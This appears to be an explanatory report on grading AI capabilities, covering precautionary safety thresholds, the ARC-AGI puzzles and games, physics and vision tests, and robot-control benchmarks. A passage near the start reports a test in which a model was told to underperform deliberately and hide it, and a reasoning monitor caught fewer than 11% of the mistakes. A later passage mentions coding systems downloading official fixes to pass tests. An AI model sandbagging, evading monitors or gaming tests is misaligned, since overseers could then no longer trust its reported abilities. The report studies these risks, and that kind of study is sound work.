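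Safety testers can reasonably treat a model as over a danger threshold before they are sure, because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is much worse than adding safeguards it doesn't need. Suppose the first mistake does 20 units of harm and the second does 1. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile when 20 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If someone is describing progress instead, and overstating a model's ability is as bad as understating it, they should say the model has reached a level only when *p* is above 50%.

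False alarms can waste computing power and delay releases. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety standards. The 5% would rise if safeguards were more burdensome or the danger were smaller, but for a threshold that concerns thousands of deaths, only a very burdensome safeguard would bring it near 50%.

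Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. A failure may mean only that the testers didn't get the model's best performance, or that the model held back. To see whether it could detect a model holding back, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own. This weakens any verdict that a model is below a threshold, including Astra's grade in self-improvement. OpenAI put Astra below High partly because it solved 78% of a set of real research bugs that had taken the company's staff hours or days to fix, which was less than the required score.

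When AISI tracks progress, it keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, because using the same limit for every model makes the results comparable over time. It knows that this understates what the latest models can do. A safety tester who wanted to know the worst a model could do would remove the limit.

Precautionary grading makes safety grades hard to compare. If one developer declares a threshold reached when it cannot rule that out, and another waits for a demonstration, the more cautious developer's model will seem more dangerous. The problem exists even within a single company. Astra's High grade in biology is a precaution, while its Critical grade in cybersecurity is based on attacks that the model carried out. Counting refusals as correct can also distort comparisons, because a model that refuses more questions gets a higher adjusted score. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in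 Astra's adjusted biology scores mostly to safety training rather than greater knowledge.

None of this justifies delaying safeguards, but it is a good reason to publish the decision separately from the evidence. A developer could report the raw scores and state whether it has shown that a model is over the threshold, has failed to rule it out, or has ruled it out. The Astra report comes close to this for biology, giving both sets of scores and the human standard for each test. Anyone charting the progress of AI should use those scores rather than the "High" label, which is meant for decisions about safeguards.

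## Learning a new task from a few examples

Most of the tests behind these grades measure how good a system already is at skills such as hacking or virology, but not how much training it needed to get there. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill at any particular task is only a product of intelligence.

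Two programs that play a card game equally well get the same grade on a test of skill, even if one learned from 20 hands and the other from 20 million. But only the first is likely to cope with a newly invented game. Developers can usually raise a system's skill at a known task by adding practice or built-in knowledge, so a high score may reflect that preparation more than the system.

An employer filling a job that never changes can reasonably treat the 20 million hands as the developer's problem. That argument is weaker for a grade that claims generality, since Morris and colleagues' grid requires general systems to learn new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, goes further and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It tries to measure this with three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC stands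 for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet released the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to six according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, and the rule differs from puzzle to puzzle.

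Here is a small invented puzzle in the same format. Each number is a colour (1 is blue, 2 is red and 3 is green), and 0 is the empty background.

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 2 0 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 0 | 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 3 3 |
| 2 2 0 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 3 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 |
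| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 |

In example 1, a red square stays and a single blue cell vanishes. The rule could be "keep red", "keep the shape on the left", "keep the shape at the top", "delete single cells" or "keep the largest shape". Example 2 has no red, the surviving shape is lower and further right than the one that vanishes, and the one that vanishes has two cells. That leaves "keep the largest shape", so the answer to the test is the green block alone.

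The examples don't quite prove that the rule is "keep the largest". "Delete any shape of one or two cells" also fits both examples, and it would leave the blue shape in the test where it is. Most people would choose "keep the largest" because it seems more natural, so the solver has to share the puzzle-writer's sense of what is natural. Chollet tried to limit these shared assumptions to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that things hold together as objects, and some basic geometry. The puzzles require no language and no facts.

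People find the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one. AI systems did badly on them for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the Foundation's latest technical report on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data still do badly, because there is no rule to memorise. Progress came from systems that keep adapting after training ends. Some train briefly on each puzzle's examples, and others, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, reason at length before they answer.

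ARC-AGI-2, which the Foundation released in March 2025, keeps the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. At least two untrained testers solved each puzzle, but the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

A high score on these puzzles doesn't require a general ability to learn. Cognizant's research lab trained a model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. The model has 75 million adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After about four hours of training on one graphics chip, it solved roughly 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's argument applies to this model as much as to the card player with 20 million hands. The Foundation suspects that the large models had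 also seen many similar puzzles in training, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering without being told what the numbers meant.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the Foundation replaced puzzles with games. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 of them, 25 public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal.

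In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. A target pattern sits in the top left corner. A player has to discover what each key does, guess that the aim is to reproduce the pattern, and realise that the container must face the right way before the paint goes in. The grid puzzles tested only working out a rule from evidence, while this game also requires the player to find the evidence, choose a goal and plan how to reach it.

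The games have at least six levels. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. The Foundation often says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. But on the 25 public games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, while only 2 of 12 finished sp80.

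### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes to finish a level with the number a person takes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio gives a low score to systems that try everything until something works. Without the squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason between moves for any length of time without lowering its score.

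The 1% score is partly theoretical because the Foundation, to save money, stops a system that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level. If the human figure is 10, the system gets 50 actions, and its lowest possible score above zero is (10/50)² = 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game of six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so the last level is worth 6/21, or 29%, of the game's score and the first about 5%. A system that finishes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21 on the game, however efficiently it plays them. The total score is the average over all games.

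The Foundation changed two parts of the rule in April 2026. At launch, the human figure was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level players could rule out the shortest route with an early choice, before they could know better. The new figure is the median among the people who completed the level. If five people finish in 10, 12, 20, 24 and 40 actions, the human figure rises from 12 to 20, and the score of a system that takes 24 actions rises from 25% to 69%.

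Each level's median includes only people who finished the level, so it describes a typical successful player. Testers earned a bonus for finishing a game, but nothing extra for finishing it in few moves.

The Foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer lower the score of an otherwise excellent game. For example, a player might comfortably beat the human figure on the first five of six levels but need 25% more actions than it on the last, which would score (1/1.25)² = 64%. The game would have scored 90% under the old cap. Under the new one, the weighted average is just over 100%, which a separate limit on each game reduces to 100%. A perfect score therefore doesn't quite mean matching the typical successful player on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

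The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level, but the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. The difference has little effect on the score of a failing system and slightly more on that of a system near the top. ARC Prize estimated that the April changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. Models were finishing very few levels then, and an unfinished level scores zero under either rule.

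### Why the early models failed

At launch, every model that the Foundation tested scored below 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored zero. The April technical report, which uses the revised rule, gives slightly different figures and puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%. When scores are this low, the ranking depends on a handful of easy opening levels and means little.

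In May the ARC Prize Foundation tried to find out what was going wrong for two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 of their recorded games. Coding assistants compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 hadn't returned its reasoning in the scored runs, so the analysis of that model used separate runs in a different mode.

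The most common failure was identifying an effect without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions into a plan. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it.

Models also mistook the games for games from their training, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Knowledge from training helps on most benchmarks, but here it caused these mistakes.

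The analysis also found models beating a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the opening level of ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level could be beaten anyway. The next level required the real mechanic, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and the model kept its mistaken assumption and never recovered. Counting completed levels would have made the first success look like evidence of understanding.

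The two models scored similarly but had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory that was often false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept considering others and didn't act on it.

A team at Duke University tried to fix such problems by building a harness that let a model write code to search the record of its earlier moves. The team developed it on three public games, and the Foundation then tested it on the rest of the public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% either way.

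Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the Duke team had worked with, although The Decoder describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. The Foundation also concludes that hand-built harnesses don't carry over to games their builders haven't seen. But bp35 also seems to be harder, since 2 of 14 people finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87, so the result can't show whether the harness failed on bp35 because the game was unfamiliar or because it was hard. It does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and control a game well enough to win, so the format didn't cause its zero without the harness.

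### From below 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly from then on. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Alberto, lists successive records of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human standard, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

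OpenAI objected to the test conditions. Its models reason at length before each move, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only the visible reply. For *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol, this time retaining its reasoning and condensing older material when the record grew too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

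That 38.3% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores. The comparable figure is 13.3%, and the difference supports OpenAI's complaint. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to every customer, if the tester reports them along with the cost. The Foundation now publishes scores from two harnesses. Its Standard harness passes on only the notes that the model writes down. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long records.

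ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored at best 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The 62.7% came from the highest reasoning setting, where Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than on the low setting (17.5%).

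The same gap appears in later models. Most of the following scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the Foundation's results table. That table doesn't list the harness, but its scores for the other two later models match their adapter scores.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
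| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The benchmark is saturated with the adapter, but with the Standard harness it still spreads the models over more than 30 points. The ranking also changes, with Fable 5.2 leading GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in one column and trailing it in the other. The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard harness measures a narrower but real skill, deciding what to write down for later.

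The Foundation announced the results of its yearly competition on 4 December 2026. Competitors must publish their systems, which run without internet access, and may design them specifically for the benchmark. Their scores therefore depend on the designers' ingenuity as well as the model's ability to learn. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release, reports that Yi-Chia Chen of the Austrian Fields Model Initiative won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, which no team had passed before. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

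### What the scores establish

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did. It beat the human figure on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before launch, the Foundation's researchers thought that even an AI that solved the games would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, they found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

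This is strong evidence against the view that current systems can only repeat skills from training. But it doesn't support an expert grade, because the comparison group was ordinary people playing a game for the first time, and nobody measured skilled puzzle-game players.

Familiarity with the format may also explain some of the gains. Developers had known what ARC-AGI-3 games looked like since March, or since a preview in the summer of 2025, and could train models on imitations. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games kept by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness is one person's benchmark and these results predate Astra, so they support testing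 on a second set of unfamiliar games more than they support dismissing the scores.

Learning of this kind is also far from universal among AI systems, even among those that do well on the older grid puzzles. These scores come from the Foundation's results table for October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
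| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

A point on ARC-AGI-3 isn't worth the same as a point on the others, because squaring pushes low scores lower. Even so, a reader who saw only the 96.5% for Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, would badly overestimate how well it handles a game that nobody has explained to it.

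Astra's 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 a game. The Foundation paid human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. They finished 42% of their attempts on the public games, so a finished game cost roughly $35, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game. The private games are harder, so people would probably need more attempts to finish one, and the true gap is likely smaller.

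Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency, so a grade depends on which resource the grader counts. The *ARC-AGI-3* report lists data, time, computation and risk as possible resources and acknowledges that reducing them all to a count of actions is a matter of opinion. Astra is more efficient than people when measured in actions but less efficient when measured in money. Counting actions is sensible when every trial is expensive or dangerous, as with a chemical plant or a patient. An office that wants a cheap assistant to learn its filing system would care more about the cost.

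### Closed rules and short memories

The games are still much better defined than most work. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. When a player finishes a level, the game moves on, confirming that the player solved it. ARC Prize says that Astra's results are not proof of AGI, and it names this closed format as the main limit. The next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

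The games also barely test learning that lasts. A player has to carry lessons from one level to the next, but a successful human attempt typically took only about eight minutes, and by design, little learned in one game helps with another. The designers treated two games as too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. A system with a perfect memory of the first 50 games would therefore have little advantage on the 51st. It could score 100% on the games and still get the zero for long-term memory storage that GPT-5 got in *A Definition of AGI*.

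ARC-AGI-3 also avoids language, so it doesn't test whether a system can learn from a new document, such as a machine manual or a change in tax law. A new employee learns from documents and practice together. A clerk, for example, reads the handbook, files some invoices, gets corrected, and still remembers the correction a month later.

A test of whether a system retains what it learns from a few examples would need tasks that share hidden rules, separated by enough unrelated work to push the early lessons out of the model's immediate input. For example, a tester could correct a system's invoice on day 3 and give it a similar invoice on day 30 without a reminder. The tester would also need to give the day 30 invoice to a copy that never received the correction, because the system might guess the rule without it. Giving the same invoice to a second copy, with the full record of the month in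 its input, would show how much worse the system does when it relies on its own memory.

Some systems might pass by searching a record instead of remembering. The approach by Alexis Fox and colleagues that won first place for papers in the 2026 competition gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did and lets it search that history with code. Morris and colleagues' grid would presumably allow this. But a search only finds what the system looks for. A clerk who remembers that one supplier always sends two copies of the same invoice will notice the second copy, but a system that relies on search has to check for duplicates to find it.

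## Understanding and acting in the physical world

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 takes place on a small grid of coloured cells, where the same move always has the same result. A cup near the edge of a table is harder to deal with. A system might calculate how fast the cup would hit the floor, judge from a video whether it is about to fall, or pick it up and move it. People call all three abilities "physical", but a system can be excellent at one and very poor at another, so each needs its own evidence.

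### Solving written physics problems

The best AI systems now do research calculations in theoretical physics about as accurately as the specialists who set them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from areas such as particle physics, cosmology and fluid flow. Specialists supplied problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unavailable in print. They often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed the conditions enough to change the answer. One problem moves a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to redo it, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days before AI agents existed.

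The agents could write and run programs, and in one version of the test they could also search the web. They had eight hours for most problems, and the researchers graded only the final answers. The table gives the number of problems each agent solved out of 50:

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
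| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost $116, or about $2.33 per problem. Each agent took each version only once, so a gap of two or three problems between the columns may be due to chance. The small gaps suggest that the models have memorised much of the research literature, because many of the problems depend on formulas a person would have to look up.

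Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. This is a problem for any test at this level, because an answer key can't measure a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the key. If five answers in a 50-question key are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%.

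No person took the whole test, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. The comparison is therefore with dozens of specialists, each working on a problem of their own choosing, which is a demanding standard. Some of these specialists used AI tools to solve their problems, so the researchers can't rule out that answers leaked. Even so, an expert grade for calculation seems fair.

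A grade for physics as a whole would need more evidence, because physicists also decide which questions are worth asking and switch to an easier related problem when the first proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues found current agents poor at both, although they base this on their own experience and not on a measurement.

Grading only the final answer can also hide bad reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) evaluates 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory of particles and the forces between them. The strongest models got more than 95% right, but some correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on two kinds of problem. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that required deriving published results, and between 19% and 74% of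 those that required working out, without outside material, what follows from changed theoretical conditions. The weaker models seem to have depended more on having seen the result before.

All of these problems are given as text. A physicist who can calculate the flow of air over a flat plate can also see that a dinner plate is about to slide off a shelf. An AI system that can do the calculation may not be able to see this, so that ability needs a separate test.

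### Judging events and spaces from images

Babies tend to look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and psychologists use this to learn what babies expect of the world. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), the designers of a test called IntPhys borrowed this method for AI. The test consists of matched videos of possible and impossible events, and its three parts cover whether objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and move along unbroken paths. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes examples of these impossible events, such as an object that disappears behind a screen and reappears elsewhere, or one that teleports.

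IntPhys 2, a 2025 successor to IntPhys, tests four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, don't change for no reason, move along unbroken paths and can't pass through one another. *PhiZero* (2026) describes the benchmark's main set as 1,012 videos in 253 groups of four, with two possible and two impossible outcomes for each scene. A model that predicts video can assign a probability to each clip. It gets a pair of one possible and one impossible clip right if it gives the possible clip the higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

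Matching the videos prevents a model from succeeding for the wrong reason. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that many video tests can be partly solved using superficial cues. If most of the impossible clips in a test were darker than the others, a model could score well by noticing the lighting. In MVP, another test with matched videos, a model answers the same question about two nearly identical clips, and the correct answers are opposite. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the clips right but none of the pairs, because a pair counts only if both answers are correct. A model that tossed a coin for each clip would get about a quarter of the pairs.

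Other tests require a model to make a prediction. In Physics-IQ, a model continues a video, and testers compare the result with what really happened. Ambiguous prompts, the choice of metric and the way testers combine scores also affect the score, according to Physics-IQ Verified, a follow-up cited in *InfiniteWorld* (2026). *InfiniteWorld* varies the physics of simulated scenes to separate what a model observes from its prior knowledge. For instance, a model relying on familiar physics would predict that a ball dropped in weak gravity lands sooner than it does. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a test called VisPhyWorld requires the model to rebuild the scene as a working simulation, which testers can run to check the model's theory.

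Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests spatial understanding, which a model could lack and still do well on the tests above. An AI agent gets about 20 interior photographs of each of 50 apartments and must draw their floor plans. It works through the apartments in order and keeps a notepad, so it can improve its method as it goes. A score of 0 corresponds to random plans and 1 to perfect ones. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had matched human performance, scoring 0.586.

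That tie is less exact than it looks, since the human score comes from only some of the apartments, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*. The scoring is also lenient. It compares which rooms connect to which, how many rooms and doors there are, and how the plan is oriented, but a mirror image scores the same as the original. None of the terms that Epoch AI lists measures room size, so an agent could get full marks without knowing whether a sofa will fit.

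Another test by Epoch AI is closer to a practical job. Its testers put together three pieces of IKEA furniture, making deliberate mistakes, and took 60 photographs along the way. The model gets a photograph, the instruction manual, and tools for zooming in and running code. It has to decide whether there is a mistake and, if so, describe it and identify the step where it happened. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* reports that GPT-6 Astra got 80% right in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 got 70%, while the best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, got 28%. Astra took about three minutes per photograph.

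Astra scored 80% on 60 photographs, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Its lead over Fable 5.1 is therefore uncertain, but the rise from 28% is far too large to be luck. Epoch AI warns that results on three pieces of furniture are weak evidence of performance on other physical tasks. Without a human score on the same photographs, the 80% score doesn't establish a capability level.

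Progress has been recent and fast. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, the leading models in June 2026 could solve many image problems that had defeated the best models a year earlier, but their geometric reasoning was still at about the level of young children. The September results come from newer models, some of which can now also steer a robot.

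### How a model moves a robot

Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movement commands, such as new positions for the joints and fingers. The motors carry out a short movement, the cameras record the result, and the model uses the new images to choose the next movement, rather than following steps written by a programmer.

Developers usually train such a model on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the model learns to produce similar movements when it sees similar images. A roboticist interviewed for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had designed challenges to push robots beyond what this method could do, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. He thought these two tasks would require a sense of force, but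 robots with only cameras did both after training on more demonstrations.

A general language model such as GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot, although its developers built it mainly for other work. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. Asked to clean up a spill, its language model could list steps such as finding a rag and going to the spill, and other software moved the robot. Later models write programs for the robot. In 2025, Google DeepMind described a version of Gemini that could find a coffee mug in an image, plan a two-finger grip on its handle and a safe path towards it, and write the code to control the robot. Astra can go further and specify the exact positions the gripper should move to.

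Language models tend to do worse at operating robots when they control more of the movement themselves. When Anthropic tested several methods of control in 2026, models mostly failed if they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks if they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained to move the robot.

Language models are also slow, and Astra may pause for several seconds before each move. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high, so a model that thinks for three seconds can't react in time to catch it. The delay is acceptable when a robot is sorting objects that stay still.

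### Language models in simulated bodies

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a test of nine language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the robot is a virtual Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model writes code to direct the robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model got five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks, during which it could save instructions for itself, and then faced scenes with different layouts and lighting.

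OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, it averaged 71.0 out of 100, compared with 57.5 for Claude Fable 5.2. The older GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, averaged 46.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes were spread very unevenly across the ten tasks. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks on the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If it completed all ten attempts at each of those four tasks, it completed only 21 of 60 attempts (35%) at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack.

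Gripping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the testers had told them it was fragile.

A test called Robots' Last Exam, released three days later, requires whole jobs instead of single tasks. Its designers took 16 workflows from the O*NET database of occupations and set them in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, the same nine-model field looked very different under two sets of conditions:

 

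| Conditions | Workflows completed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Grippers that move freely through the air, with a movable camera | Claude Fable 5.2: 5; Claude Opus 5.5: 2; GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 |
| A simulated Astribot S1 robot, with a body and two arms of limited reach | None, for any of the nine models |

When the designers cut the jobs into single steps and prepared the scene for each one, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80, or 57.5%. This helps to explain the low scores on whole jobs. If every step had a 57.5% chance of success and a failed step ended the job, a three-step job would succeed 19% of the time and a five-step job about 6% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a robot can sometimes recover from a failure, but a system that completes more than half of single steps can still finish almost no whole jobs.

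The two tests also rank the models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 13.5 points on Artificial Analysis's tasks, but completed only one workflow in Robots' Last Exam, while Fable completed five. The choice of tasks may also have affected the ranking on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks from a group of universities, where GPT-6 Astra briefly took first place ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did very well on tasks that required some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and struggled with those that required precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models showed the opposite pattern, so a couple more precision tasks might have put one of them first.

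Help from software can matter as much as the choice of model. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra or a related model used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright.

With the original controls, the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI processing cost of $164. When Robocurve let it adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and a cost of about $13 an attempt.

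A simulation can also make a task too easy, because a coding agent could read the simulator's files to learn exactly where a cup is without looking at it, much as some coding systems have downloaded the official fix. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which adapts 26 robotics benchmarks for coding agents, therefore includes rules about what the agents may access.

### A robot on a production line

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each car required, a job known as kitting. It succeeded 96% of the time. The company calls this a pilot.

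The robot did the job without a person steering it. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), a reasoning model followed the workflow while an action model controlled the arms and hands, and the robot could correct its own errors. The developers had first given the models a few weeks of additional training.

The meaning of 96% depends on what counts as an attempt. If it is the success rate for each bracket, and a tray holds ten, only about 66% of trays would be free of errors. If it is the rate for whole trays, the robot is much better than that. The rate also depends on whether retries are allowed. A robot that succeeds on 80% of single tries reaches 96% if it gets a second try, because both tries fail only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Counting a corrected mistake as a success is reasonable for a factory that cares about the finished tray, as long as the correction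 doesn't hold up the line. A manager would therefore need to know the number of trays per hour as well as the percentage.

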